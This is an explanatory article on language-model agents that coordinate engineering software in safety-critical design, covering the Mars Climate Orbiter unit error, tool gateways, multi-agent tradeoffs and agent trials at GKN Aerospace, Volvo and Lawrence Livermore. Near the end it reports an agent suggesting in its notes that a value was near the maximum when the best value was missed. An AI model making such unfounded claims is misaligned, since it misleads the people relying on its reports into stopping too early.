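# AI agents that coordinate engineering tools: displacement, over-reliance and oversight in safety-critical design

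## What does coordinating engineering tools involve, and why has it resisted automation?

AI agents that coordinate engineering tools are programs, built around a large language model, that decide which engineering software to run, with which inputs and in what order, and pass the results from one program to the next. Engineers have long done this work by hand or with small programs of their own. It takes a good deal of their time, and in one famous case a mistake in it led to the loss of a spacecraft. Handing it to agents is contentious because many of the products are ones like aircraft engines and medical devices, where a wrong number can kill someone.

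### What a systems engineer looks after

Building an aircraft takes structural engineers, electrical engineers, software developers and many other specialists, each using their own software. Systems engineering is the discipline of combining their work into one coherent product. NASA's *SEH 2.0 Fundamentals of Systems Engineering*, a chapter of the agency's handbook, defines a system as a combination of elements that together produce a needed capability, including people and procedures as well as hardware and software. What the whole can do beyond its separate parts comes mainly from how the parts connect, so somebody has to manage those connections.

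That person divides the requirements (statements of what the system "shall" do) among the parts, weighs designs against each other, and defines the interfaces. An interface is an agreed boundary across which two parts, teams or programs exchange something. It can be a bolted flange or a data file with a fixed layout and units.

The systems engineer also oversees verification, which checks whether the product meets its written requirements, and validation, which checks whether it does what its users need where they will use it. A brake that stops a car within the specified forty metres passes verification, but it fails validation if drivers on wet roads need it to stop within thirty.

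Many organisations now keep requirements, parts, interfaces and behaviour in a system model, a shared formal description that software can search. Singam and Carter, in *Model-Based Systems Engineering (MBSE)*, an entry in the online systems engineering guide SEBoK, contrast this with the older practice of spreading the same information across many separate documents, each in its own format. These models are usually written in SysML, the Systems Modeling Language. In practice, the model seldom covers everything. Bank and Herber (2026) point out in *GenAI Workbench* that requirements, system architecture and detailed geometry often still sit in disconnected tools. The remedy they propose is so far only a concept.

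A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. *Safety Critical*, an explainer from the engineering association IEEE, says such systems place special demands on the development process, verification methods and the evidence engineers must produce before anyone uses the system. That evidence may include figures copied from one program into another.

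### One design change, from requirement to sign-off

*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes a task of this kind at the engines division of GKN Aerospace, a Swedish maker of jet engine components. The part is a turbine rear structure, the fixed frame behind the engine's turbine. The engine's manufacturer generally keeps the model of the whole engine and calculates the loads, and GKN has to show that its part can bear them. When the manufacturer redesigns a neighbouring component, the loads change and GKN's engineers must redo the strength analysis.

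The change arrives as a revised requirement that the structure carry new forces. A systems engineer enters it in the system model and follows the links to see which parts and earlier analyses relied on the old figures. The wording is often ambiguous. For example, it may be unclear whether the forces are the largest expected in service or whether the manufacturer has already multiplied them by a safety factor. If the file doesn't settle this, somebody has to call the manufacturer and ask.

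The load data come next. In the test case by Pradas-Gómez and colleagues, they differ from the previous delivery in four ways, chosen because the company recognised that such differences regularly took up engineers' time. The file is in YAML, but the company's load-processing program reads JSON (both are text formats for structured data). Its units are imperial, while the last delivery used SI, the international metric system. It calls the attachment points "left" and "right", while the existing model calls them "port" and "starboard". The manufacturer has also asked, separately from the raw data, for every force in the x direction to be multiplied by 1.04. An engineer has to notice all four differences, convert the file, match the names and apply the factor before picking out the worst load cases for the simulation.

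The simulation uses a finite element model, which divides the structure into many small pieces and computes the stress in each. Here the geometry and the mesh of pieces stay as they were. Keeping them is a matter of judgement, since a mesh that was fine enough for the old loads may be too coarse where the new ones concentrate, and the solver will compute an answer even if it is.

The work also includes hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways in which a system could cause harm. SEBoK's *System Safety* describes it as identifying hazards and their causes, predicting the severity and probability of the consequences, and then removing or reducing them. Suppose the new loads halve the structure's strength margin. An estimate of how likely the frame is to crack may have rested on the old margin. The people who made that estimate probably work in another team and use another program, so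 somebody has to realise that they need to be told.

The last step is sign-off. Under the "do, check and approve" routine common in the industry, one engineer does the analysis, another checks it, and a named person accepts responsibility for the result. The checker has to be able to trace each number back through the conversions to the file it came from.

This work is mainly translation, spotting what is missing, choosing a method and talking to other people, with very little calculation. Much of it depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. When Pradas-Gómez and colleagues prepared the GKN case, they had to add steps that experienced engineers supplied from memory because the company's written procedure left them out. They write that new engineers may understand the physics but still struggle with the company's particular tools, while veterans know the method but lack the time to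 keep up with frequent software changes.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

Skilled people get this work wrong too. Mars Climate Orbiter launched in December 1998 to study the Martian weather and was lost on 23 September 1999, just after it began firing its main engine to enter orbit. The loss cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*.

On the way to Mars, sunlight pressing on the orbiter's lopsided solar array gradually sped up the flywheels that held the craft steady. Small thrusters fired periodically so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off its path, so navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) needed to know how strong the push was. They took the figure from a file that ground software produced from the spacecraft's data.

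NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to that file. The interface specification required impulse, which is force multiplied by time, in newton-seconds, but the ground software wrote it in pound-force seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated every firing by that factor. For example, it treated a push of 10 pound-force seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds, as 10 newton-seconds.

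The navigators were aiming for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. Their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres in the week before arrival, and to as little as 110 kilometres an hour before the engine burn. The orbiter needed to stay at least 80 kilometres up to survive. A reconstruction after the loss, using the corrected units, put the closest approach at 57 kilometres.

The investigators also listed eight contributing causes, most of which involved one group failing to pass information to another. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft over once a day to cancel the build-up of spin, but they dropped the plan after further study, and the navigators never heard about the decision. The navigation team had joined shortly before launch and taken no part in testing the ground software. They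 also didn't know until long after launch that the orbiter was computing the velocity changes itself, in the correct units, and sending them to Earth. The board thought an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the units error.

There were warnings during the flight. For the first four months, the navigators could not use the files because of format errors and faulty attitude data, so they relied on emails telling them when the thrusters were firing. Engineers had repaired the files by April 1999, and within a week the numbers looked wrong. But most of the thrust pointed across the line of sight from Earth, where Doppler measurements could not detect it directly, and the team pursued the discrepancy by email instead of through the project's formal procedure for anomalies. JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* quotes the laboratory's director, Edward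 Stone, on "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error".

The format errors and the unit error were in the same files, but only the format errors stopped the files from loading. When a file will not load, people work on it until somebody fixes it. Once it loads, they easily assume that its contents are correct.

### Why the older automation breaks

Engineers have been trying for decades to automate passing data between tools, but each of the main approaches has problems at the interfaces.

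Knowledge-based engineering stores experts' rules and ready-made geometric elements in software so that a program can carry out routine design tasks automatically, such as laying out a wing's ribs again whenever someone changes the span. Its developers must first write an ontology, a fixed vocabulary of the things and properties that the program can handle. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues write in the March 2026 preprint of their paper that the system cannot represent a design parameter the developers did not foresee, even if it turns out to matter. The people who can extend the vocabulary are typically not the people doing the analysis. The approach suits early concepts, where a team can fix the range of possible designs in advance, but it is rarely workable in detailed design and certification, where data formats and methods keep changing. *An Ontology-Based Approach for Knowledge Lifecycle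 Management within Aircraft Lifecycle Phases* (Verhagen, 2013) addresses this problem with a model for measuring how engineering knowledge changes and a method for building applications that can cope with those changes.

Graphical workflow managers, such as modeFRONTIER and ANSYS Workbench, connect existing tools without changing them. An engineer draws each program as a box, connects outputs to inputs with lines, and lets the software run the chain, often hundreds of times in search of a better design. Setting up the chain takes the most time. *Knowledge architecture supporting the next generation of MDO in the AGILE paradigm* (van Gent, Aigner and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of projects at the German Aerospace Center and in other European research programmes, in which assembling the first automated chain took 60 to 80 percent of the project's time. It also cites a comparison with traditional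 design, in which the automated method took 133 percent more time for the first design iteration but afterwards produced ten times as many iterations. These are mostly research projects that joined tools from several organisations, so the share of time spent on assembly is probably lower inside a single company with a settled set of programs. Some of the obstacles were not technical. Partners worried about their intellectual property, and results from a specialist's program were harder to trust when someone else ran it.

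Once the chain works, people want to change it. If a team adds or replaces a tool, or decides to optimise for fuel instead of weight, it has to rework the connections. In *Agile MDAO Systems*, van Gent (2019) calls this the reconfiguration hurdle. His remedy was to describe the whole chain as a mathematical graph, from which software could generate the executable workflow. On benchmark problems, this cut the time for setting up and changing a workflow by 57 percent. For AGILE, the larger European framework that included his method, van Gent estimates a saving of 39 percent. *The AGILE4.0 Project* (2023), on the successor project, puts the reduction in set-up time at 40 percent. Even with these savings, the team still had to specify each new problem for the software.

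Scripts are the cheapest option and probably the most common. An engineer writes a short program that reads the load file, rearranges the numbers and starts the solver. The code relies on the engineer's assumptions about the file, and the four changes in the GKN delivery show how it can fail when the file changes. The script stops at once on the new format because it cannot read YAML. The new names for the attachment points get through the first step but make the finite element run fail later. The other two changes let the run finish with the wrong loads. If the script reads pounds-force as newtons, the structure appears to carry less than a quarter of its true load. If it leaves out the 1.04 factor, the x forces come out about 4 percent too low, which nobody is likely to notice by looking at the results.

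Some of this brittleness is useful. When a script halts on an unfamiliar file, an engineer at least knows to look at it. Because the script does the same thing every time, a team can verify it once and rely on it as long as the inputs keep the same format. A programmer can also make it check the units if the file states them, but can't write checks for changes that nobody has thought of. Companies tend either to keep adding rules until users can no longer follow the system, or to rely on the few experts who know how to patch it, which is slow and leaves the company vulnerable when they are away.

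### Language models and agents

Van Gent's thesis ended by proposing "bots" that would behave like a human colleague. Given a design question, a bot would rearrange the chain of tools, run it and return an answer. He left most of the bots for others to build, and language models have since provided a general way to attempt building them.

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict how a text continues. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues adopt a definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, although the model only requests each tool and ordinary software runs it. Nobody has to write out the steps beforehand, because the agent can read the company's procedure and the new file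 and work out what to do. One such agent handled all four changes in the GKN delivery this way. An agent can also choose different steps the next time it runs on the same file, because the selection of each token usually involves chance.

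## How does a language-model agent run engineering tools?

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues use the term "agentic framework" for the software that runs the tools a model requests and returns the results to it. At GKN they used Claude Code, which runs in a terminal window and works on the files in the engineer's folders.

### The loop

Before each step, the framework assembles the context window, which is all the text the model can draw on when it generates the next token. It contains the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the engineer's request and a record of the session so far. A model from an outside supplier has no built-in information about a company's own programs and procedures, so it can follow a procedure only if somebody adds that procedure to the context or the agent can fetch it. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues keep the standing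 instructions general and let the agent fetch the relevant procedure for each job, so the company doesn't have to rebuild the agent whenever a method changes.

The model then either answers or requests a tool. In an example from Pradas-Gómez and colleagues, an engineer asks for the yield strength of the titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V at 400 °C, meaning the stress at which it starts to deform permanently. Without tools, the model answers from its training and gives 880 megapascals, the figure for room temperature. If the framework offers a materials database, the model instead generates a tool call containing the name of the database function, the alloy, the temperature and the temperature's unit. The framework runs the query and gets 620 megapascals. A designer who used the room-temperature figure would overestimate the strength by about 42 percent.

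Many current models also generate working notes before they answer or call a tool. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model that starts in the wrong direction tends to continue that way, and the notes give it a chance to change course. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues give this example: if one T-shirt takes five hours to dry, how long do three take? A model without notes multiplies and answers fifteen hours, while a model with notes first writes that the shirts can hang side by side and then answers five.

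When a tool has run, the framework adds its output to the context and the model takes the next step. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the cycle as three equations:

aₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the history at step t, which at the start contains only the task. The model, π, picks an action aₜ based on that history. The environment E, which includes the tools, returns an observation oₜ, and f adds both the action and the observation to the history. If the tools are deterministic, π is the only source of randomness. But every later choice depends on the history, so a misreading at step 3 can still affect step 30.

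In one of the GKN sessions, the engineer pointed the agent to the task description and asked for a plan. The agent read the description, fetched the company's procedure and compared the new load file with the previous analysis. It identified all four changes in the delivery in its working notes and proposed a seven-step plan. After the engineer approved the plan, the agent looked up the documentation of the load-processing program, wrote a script, ran it and checked the output, which included six files of load cases for the finite element model.

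The cycle ends when the model generates a reply to the engineer instead of another tool call. This may happen because the work is finished, the question needs no tool, essential information is missing, or the model has hit an obstacle, such as a file it has no permission to open. In each case, the model stops through the same token-by-token process that generates the rest of its output. If a load file doesn't make clear whether the forces already include a safety factor, the model may reply with a question, or it may pick one interpretation and continue. The engineer can watch the steps as they happen and interrupt, but has to notice that the agent has picked an interpretation.

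### Tool gateways and the Model Context Protocol

The framework also needs a way to reach each tool. If developers write a separate connection for every pairing of model and tool, four models and twenty tools require eighty connections. With a shared standard, each model and each tool needs only one, for a total of twenty-four. The most widely used standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that monthly downloads of MCP's development kits have passed 400 million. Automated systems make many software downloads, so the number of people using MCP is certainly much smaller.

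To offer a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a provider runs a program called a server. The framework requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. The MCP specification requires servers to validate all inputs. If a value is out of range, the server should return an error that explains the problem, so that the model can correct the call and try again. A server can also pause until the user answers a question. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the July 2026 version, gives the example of a tool that needs a yes or no to "Delete 3 files?" before it continues. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

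An open-source MCP server for SysML v2, the new version of the systems modelling language, shows why such a gateway is useful to systems engineers. Software can create and change the parts of a system model through SysML v2's standard programming interface, but the interface accepts only requests whose structure exactly matches the language's formal definition. Language models often get these structures slightly wrong when they write them directly, and one malformed request partway through a long series of changes can corrupt the system model or force the whole job to restart.

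The server avoids this by putting conventional code between the language model and the database. Suppose an architect asks for a use case (a description of something people do with the system) for adjusting the driver's seat in a car. The language model calls a tool for creating use cases and gives it only a name and a short description. The server's code builds the full request from SysML's official definitions, sends it and reports back. The language model then checks whether the system model already includes a "driver", creates one if it doesn't, and calls another tool to link the driver to the use case. The server checks inputs before committing a change and returns an error if any are invalid. It can also put the agent's changes on a separate branch of the system model for the architect to review.

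A gateway also restricts what an agent can do. If the server has no tool for deleting parts, the agent can't delete them unless it has another route to the database. But the server mainly checks the form of a request, so it would accept a link between the seat and the wrong person. The accuracy of the system models that agents build needs separate testing.

Units cause a similar problem. A schema that requires only a number will accept 10 whether the value is in newton-seconds or pound-force seconds, the two units confused in the Mars Climate Orbiter error. Developers can reduce the risk by putting the unit in the input's name or requiring it as a separate input, as the titanium database does. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises developers to name inputs unambiguously, for example "user_id" instead of "user".

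To link two parts of a system model, the agent has to copy their identifiers, which are long strings of letters and digits, from the results of earlier calls. Anthropic found that Claude made fewer mistakes in retrieval tasks when tools replaced such strings with meaningful names. Identifiers matter more in the July 2026 version of MCP, because the protocol no longer keeps track of a session between calls. If a tool acts on a particular branch of a system model, the agent may have to pass the branch's identifier with each call. If the agent passed an old identifier, the tool would edit the wrong version even though the tool was working correctly.

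### Many small tools or a few large ones

SysML v2 defines more than 450 kinds of model element. An agent with separate tools to create, change and fetch each kind would need more than 1,350 tools, and its language model would have to choose among them at every step.

A long list of tools uses many tokens, slows the model down and leads to more errors in choosing tools. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) measured these effects with tools for managing cloud services. The descriptions of 120 tools took up more than 166,000 tokens for some models, and with that many tools Qwen3-MAX, a Chinese model, needed over 100 seconds to choose and prepare a call. As the list grew, models picked more unsuitable tools, and the share of cases in which they called no tool rose from 8 to 19 percent. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites research in which accuracy also fell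 when developers added tools with similar meanings. Engineering companies are likely to have this problem because they may keep several generations of a load-processing program.

One solution is to show the model only the tools it is likely to need. *TRACER* (2026) tested a method that picks 5 tools from a list of 128. On its main benchmark, three of the four models chose the right tool more often from the short list than from the full one, and GPT-5.4 improved by 4.7 percentage points. On a benchmark of banking tasks, however, two of the models did better with the full list. *InData* (2025) found that large models answered data-analysis questions better with all 100 tools than with only the tools used in the verified solution, while smaller models did better with the shorter list. A company would have to test its own tools with its own model to know whether a shorter list helps.

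Combining operations into larger tools also shortens the list of tools. Anthropic recommends this for operations that usually occur together, such as finding a free slot and booking a meeting. A company can test such a tool once, and the model has fewer steps to get wrong. But a large tool fixes the order of the steps inside it. If GKN had given its agent a single tool that expected load files in JSON and SI units and carried out all the later steps, the new delivery would have caused the same trouble as it does for an ordinary script. The engineer would also have had fewer intermediate results to inspect.

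The SysML server's designers compromised on how many separate tools to provide. A package, which groups parts of a system model, has its own creation tool, but the documentation attached to it needs no separate call. The designers also recommend one general tool for closely related kinds of element, and several servers for different aspects of the model, so that developers can match the tools to the task.

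Anthropic also suggests letting agents write code that calls the tools. Direct calls put every tool definition and result into the model's context, whereas a program can pass data from one tool to the next without the model reading all of it. The GKN agent worked partly in this way when it wrote its processing script. However, somebody then has to check the program.

### Deterministic delegation

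Language models generate numbers the same way they generate words, so they can produce a plausible but wrong figure, and a different one on the next attempt. Deterministic delegation is a way to keep these errors and inconsistencies out of engineering results. The model interprets the request and coordinates the work, while verified tools do every calculation that anyone will rely on. Raymond Madachy of the Naval Postgraduate School describes the approach in *INSIGHT* (2026), the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), and demonstrates it with conversational assistants for estimating reliability and cost.

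The user describes a problem in ordinary language, and the assistant translates it into the inputs the tool needs. If an input is missing, the assistant fills in a default or asks the user. It then shows a table of all the inputs, which the user can correct as often as needed. The assistant sends the request to the tool only after the user has confirmed the table. The answer comes with the assumptions and a link that opens the tool with the same inputs, so a colleague can rerun the calculation without the assistant. Written instructions forbid the assistant to do the calculation itself, and a schema limits what it can send.

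The defaults can make up most of the input. In one of Madachy's examples, a user asks how much systems engineering effort a naval command and communications project will need. The user gives the number of requirements, 250 of ordinary difficulty and 180 difficult ones, and asks for realistic values for the rest. The assistant supplies 19 of the 21 entries in the input table, including 40 interfaces, a "high" rating for technology risk and a labour cost of $20,000 a month. The cost model returns 107.9 person-months and about $2.16 million. The arithmetic is reliable, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on those 19 entries, and the user has to know enough about such projects to spot a bad one.

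The reliability assistant works with a shorter list. It needs the mean time between failures θ, the length of the mission t and the number of identical units m, any one of which can do the job alone. The tool then calculates:

R = e^(−t/θ),  R_system = 1 − (1 − R)^m

R is the probability that one unit survives the mission. The system fails only if all m units fail, so the tool multiplies their failure probabilities. Madachy asks for the five-day reliability of a ship's power plant with three diesel generators. The request doesn't include a failure rate, so the assistant assumes a mean of 2,000 hours between failures and states this assumption. Over 120 hours, each generator's reliability is 0.9418 and the plant's is 0.9998. With a mean of 1,000 hours instead, the plant would be about seven times as likely to fail.

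In this case the assistant presents the assumption with the result. The published excerpt of its instructions tells it to state any value it has estimated, but not to wait for the user's approval. Someone in a hurry could easily copy the 0.9998 and skip the sentence about the 2,000 hours. Madachy's examples demonstrate the method but don't measure how often the assistants misinterpret a request.

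Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the units fail independently. In an invented example, two pumps supply coolant to a machine, and either is enough. Each has a reliability of 0.95, so it fails with probability 0.05. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the system's reliability is 0.9975.

Now suppose that 10 percent of each pump's failure probability comes from a shared cause that disables both, such as contaminated coolant. The shared cause has a probability of 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, which leaves 0.045 for each pump's separate failures. The system survives if the shared cause doesn't occur and the pumps don't both fail separately:

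R_system = (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.045²) ≈ 0.993

The probability of failure is now about 0.007 instead of 0.0025, nearly three times as high. A verified tool computes both results correctly, so if the agent has wrongly assumed independence, rerunning the calculation with the same inputs will give the same misleading answer.

The choice of tool can also introduce the assumption that failures are independent. Madachy's simpler calculator has three inputs, none of which can represent a shared cause of failure. His other tool, which evaluates diagrams of connected blocks, could represent a shared cause as an extra block that must also survive. In the article, the assistant's analysis of a combat system with that second tool includes a note that failures are assumed to be independent. Its answer about the generators has no such note, although three generators on one ship may well share a fuel supply.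 A confirmation table helps with this only if its designers include the assumptions as well as the numbers.

In Madachy's examples, the model does little more than fill in a form for an existing tool. The GKN agent had more freedom: Pradas-Gómez and colleagues also assign the engineering calculations to verified tools, but their agent wrote a new script for the unit conversion and the factor of 1.04. Nobody had verified this script beforehand, and a mistake in it would have changed the loads. As a safeguard, they save the script with the inputs and outputs so that engineers can read it.

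### One agent or several

Developers can use a single agent to coordinate the tools or divide the work among several, each with its own instructions and tools. *Using AI tools for SE* (Bell, Longshore and Madachy, 2024) describes three arrangements for systems engineering. In the simplest, an engineer works with one model and decides what to ask next. In a fixed sequence, specialised agents for requirements, architecture, traceability and risk run one after another, and each gives its output to the engineer. In a hierarchy, a managing agent assigns tasks to the specialists and combines their work into one answer.

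They tried the first two on the design of an all-terrain bicycle. A chat with GPT-4o produced 22 requirements, 4 use cases, 18 functions and 13 risks. None of the use cases covered maintenance. One of the risks was insufficient battery life on an electric bike, although the original description never mentioned a motor or a battery. They judged that the model had overrated the severity of this risk. Each step used the results of earlier ones, so an invented feature could pass from one document to the next unless the engineer removed it. They used a different model, Llama 3, for the fixed sequence, so the exercise can't show which arrangement works better.

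A single agent today can run many steps without a new prompt, and it keeps the whole history in one place. Agents in a team have to summarise what they know for each other, and details can get lost. Suppose one agent at GKN prepared the loads and another ran the simulation. If the first agent didn't mention that the loads already included the factor of 1.04, the second might apply it again. People made the same kind of mistake on Mars Climate Orbiter, when the navigators were not told that engineers had dropped the daily flip.

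*Silo-Bench* (2026) measured this loss by dividing the information for a task among several agents and comparing their success rate with that of one agent that had all of it. The success rate was 15 to 49 percent lower for teams of two and, on the harder tasks, 80 to 100 percent lower for teams of fifty. But one agent can't always have all the information. An engine manufacturer may not want a supplier's agent to read its full model, and then the two companies' agents would have to exchange messages.

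Teams of agents can outperform a single agent when the work divides into separate parts. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On financial analysis, a team under a managing agent performed 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team performed 39 to 70 percent worse. Teams also tended to lose efficiency on tasks with many tools, because splitting the computing budget left each agent with less for complicated tool use. Adding agents generally made the results worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time.

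None of the six benchmarks involved engineering analysis, and none of the agent systems tested used a fixed sequence of specialists. Even so, the GKN task has many dependent steps and several tools, so it looks more like the planning tasks than the financial ones. Comparing twenty alternative designs would be a more promising job for a team of agents, because each design can be analysed separately.

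If a company does use several agents, how they communicate matters. Kim and colleagues found that agents working independently, with nobody checking their results before combining them, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. With a managing agent, the factor was 4.4. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that structured coordination can limit the overhead of adding agents.

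A managing agent makes it harder for the engineer to check intermediate results. In a fixed sequence, the engineer can check the requirements before the architecture agent uses them. A managing agent normally returns one combined answer, although Bell and colleagues note that some software also lets a person approve the delegated tasks. Whoever signs off the result still has to trace each number to its source, which may mean reading the messages between the agents, if the framework has kept them.

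## What coordination work have agents done on real engineering tasks?

At GKN Aerospace, an agent converted a new delivery of loads into a form that the company's analysis programs accept, a job normally done by a structural engineer. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues described the trial in a March 2026 preprint and published the final version in the December 2026 issue of the *Journal of Mechanical Design*. Both versions have the same main result, but the journal version covers a longer chain of steps and adds an account of what went wrong during development.

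### Two engineers at GKN

The trial used the load delivery for the turbine rear structure, which differed from the previous delivery in four ways. The researchers staged the delivery, but the written procedure and the load-processing program were the company's own. The agent could find the changes in file format, units and attachment-point names by inspecting the files. The task description stated the correction factor of 1.04, so the agent only had to apply it. In a live project, a request to apply such a factor might arrive in an email that the agent never receives.

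Two GKN engineers did the task with the agent and supervised it differently. One, who was used to working with agents, approved its plan and let it do the whole job before inspecting the script and the output files. The output included the load cases for the simulation, a table of the most severe loads and a comparison with the previous analysis.

The other engineer was new to agents and asked the agent for one step at a time, first to read the inputs and then to process a single load case. They checked each result before requesting the next step, and learned the task and the company's program along the way. The final files were identical to those from the other session. Both engineers confirmed the agent's actions were easy to follow.

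Pradas-Gómez and colleagues take the step-by-step session as evidence that engineers can keep learning while an agent handles the details. The evidence is thin, and they acknowledge that two people can't represent the profession. The agent's output was also correct in both sessions, so neither engineer had a mistake to catch, and the trial can't show which way of supervising is safer. Nobody did the task without an agent for comparison, so any time saving is still unmeasured. The researchers leave a controlled study of accuracy, time and confidence for later.

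### Ten runs without an engineer

Engineers had little time to spare, so the researchers also ran the agent without them. They gave it a fixed request to prepare the loads, build the finite element model and solve it. For these runs, they rebuilt the agent in a different framework, Pydantic-AI, and replaced the connection to the supercomputer that runs the solver with a mock one. The runs therefore tested whether the agent would request the right calculation, but not how it would handle a busy or failing supercomputer.

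All ten runs gave correct results. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues also report ten out of ten in the preprint, but those runs covered only the load preparation. A preprint run passed if its load values matched the output from the first engineer's session, which a company expert had checked, and if a language model classified the script as handling all four changes. For the journal version, the company expert defined the correct answers and checked the complete logs and results by hand. Ten passes on one scenario are too few to establish high reliability, but they make it unlikely that the two engineers succeeded by luck.

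The researchers again tried using a language model as a judge, and its verdicts matched the expert's on every run. But every run was correct, so they didn't test whether the judge could recognise a wrong one. This matters because they expect a company to need hundreds of test scenarios, far too many for people to check by hand.

In another test, the researchers told the agent to stop and report if the delivery didn't match the written procedure. In all ten runs, it again stopped before running the load program and listed all four differences. So the agent can adapt to an unfamiliar file or halt like an ordinary script, depending on its instructions. Someone at the company has to decide beforehand which differences are harmless enough for the agent to handle alone.

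The researchers got these results after fixing several problems. They had set up some connections wrongly, so the agent couldn't reach certain tools or fetched the wrong document. One company document gave a supercomputer setting that contradicted another document. Smaller models invented facts, built on their own early mistakes and had trouble finding information in long contexts, so the researchers moved up from Anthropic's Haiku to Sonnet and then to Opus. The final version used Claude Opus 4.6.

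Pradas-Gómez and colleagues expect contradictory documents to be common in companies where many people have written procedures over decades. They think the finished agent would do worse on such documents, but they didn't test this. They also didn't vary the wording of the request or the set of tools, and the task had no branches or repeated design cycles. The agent never had to create geometry, generate a mesh or interpret an image. GKN paid for part of the research and employs the lead researcher, but the test case, tools and session transcripts are public, so others can repeat the work.

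### Translating between specialists at Volvo

Volvo Group already uses language models for coordination in production. *LLM-Powered Workflow Optimization for Multidisciplinary Software Development* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a web server inside the company's vehicles that lets apps and fleet services read a vehicle's state and adjust comfort settings. Each endpoint, a function that an app can call, relies on signals that travel over the CAN bus, the vehicle's internal network.

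To build an endpoint, someone has to match signals to properties in the app. The network may report speed in metres per second while the app needs kilometres per hour, or the time may arrive as separate signals for minutes and seconds. The signal definitions were often so terse that developers had to ask specialists, and one unclear signal could delay work for days. Volvo had set up a group to coordinate these questions, but developers began to bypass it. The project needed 15 to 20 full-time engineers, and one endpoint could take ten weeks from specification to finished code.

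In the new system, a language model first writes code to read and set each signal. The model then matches properties to signals, filling in a form that lists every value mapping and unit conversion, and completes a template to produce the endpoint. The order of these steps never changes, so the model has much less freedom than GKN's agent. Software tests the signal code and returns any failures to the model to correct. When a match is uncertain, the system flags it for a person.

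Wang and colleagues compared the system's results for 192 endpoints, involving 776 signals, with production code that Volvo's engineers had written using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Of the code the system generated for individual properties, 97.6 percent was correct, and this correct code covered 90.2 percent of what the engineers had written. The system took an average of 396 seconds per endpoint, about five hours less than engineers with Copilot, which saved an estimated 979 hours across all the endpoints.

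The 396 seconds are machine time, however. Specialists still have to settle the matches that the system flags, and the comparison doesn't clearly count their time. The comparison also covers only the hours of development work, not the ten weeks that an endpoint could take from start to finish. Because the system's output was checked against the engineers' code, any mistakes in that code would count as correct.

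With the original signal descriptions, the system found only 45 percent of the right matches, but it found 92.5 percent after a language model had expanded the descriptions. When engineers did the matching and the system did the rest, the combined score for correctness and coverage rose from 93.7 to 97.2 percent, but each endpoint took another 2.5 hours. Wang and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify at this scale. They may well be right for a comfort setting, but the time would seem well worth it if the signal controlled the brakes.

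The system replaced many of the conversations between developers and specialists. It also removed a check by control engineers, who used to review endpoints for limits specific to the vehicle, such as access permissions and allowed values. The model now applies these limits when it generates the code, but only if someone has written them into the specification.

All six people who had worked both with and without the new system, four specialists and two developers, gave it the highest score for communication. One of the study's four researchers works for Volvo.

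### Choosing the next simulation

GKN and Volvo could compare the agent's work with a known answer. This is harder when agents decide which designs to simulate next, because nobody knows the best design in advance. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) describes MADA, a team of three agents given this task at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. One agent generates meshes, another submits jobs to the supercomputer and monitors them, and the third analyses the results and proposes new designs.

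Scientists use the supercomputer and most of the software for real work, although no product depended on the results. The problems came from fusion research, in which lasers compress a small capsule of fuel. Unstable boundaries between materials can spoil the compression.

In the largest test, the agents looked for conditions that would keep a heavy fluid and a light one from mixing. They could vary ten settings, two of which controlled the pattern of the initial disturbance between the fluids. The measure of mixing was:

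Q = (1/A) ∫ 4α(1 − α) dA

Here α is the proportion of heavy fluid at each point, and A is the area of the simulated region. Q is 0 if the fluids are completely separate and 1 if they are evenly mixed everywhere.

The agents began with 200 simulations. The two best designs used different disturbance patterns, so it was unclear whether the patterns or the other settings explained their performance. The agents proposed refining both designs and running two smaller studies with the patterns swapped. One of the swap studies used only 60 of the campaign's 1,800 runs and produced the best design, with a Q of 0.0179. The two direct refinements used 1,420 runs in total and got no lower than 0.0202. An experienced analyst might also have thought of swapping the patterns, and nobody ran the campaign by hand for comparison.

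A smaller test compared agents with a conventional optimisation method. The agents looked for the surface shape on a copper target that would produce the smallest or largest jet of metal after an impact, using a fast approximate model instead of full simulations. In all five attempts at the smallest jet, they reached the best possible value within 40 trials, while many of the conventional searches got stuck at worse values. When they looked for the largest jet, they settled on a good value but missed the best one. An agent suggested in its notes that this value might already be close to the maximum, which could easily have persuaded a scientist to stop looking.

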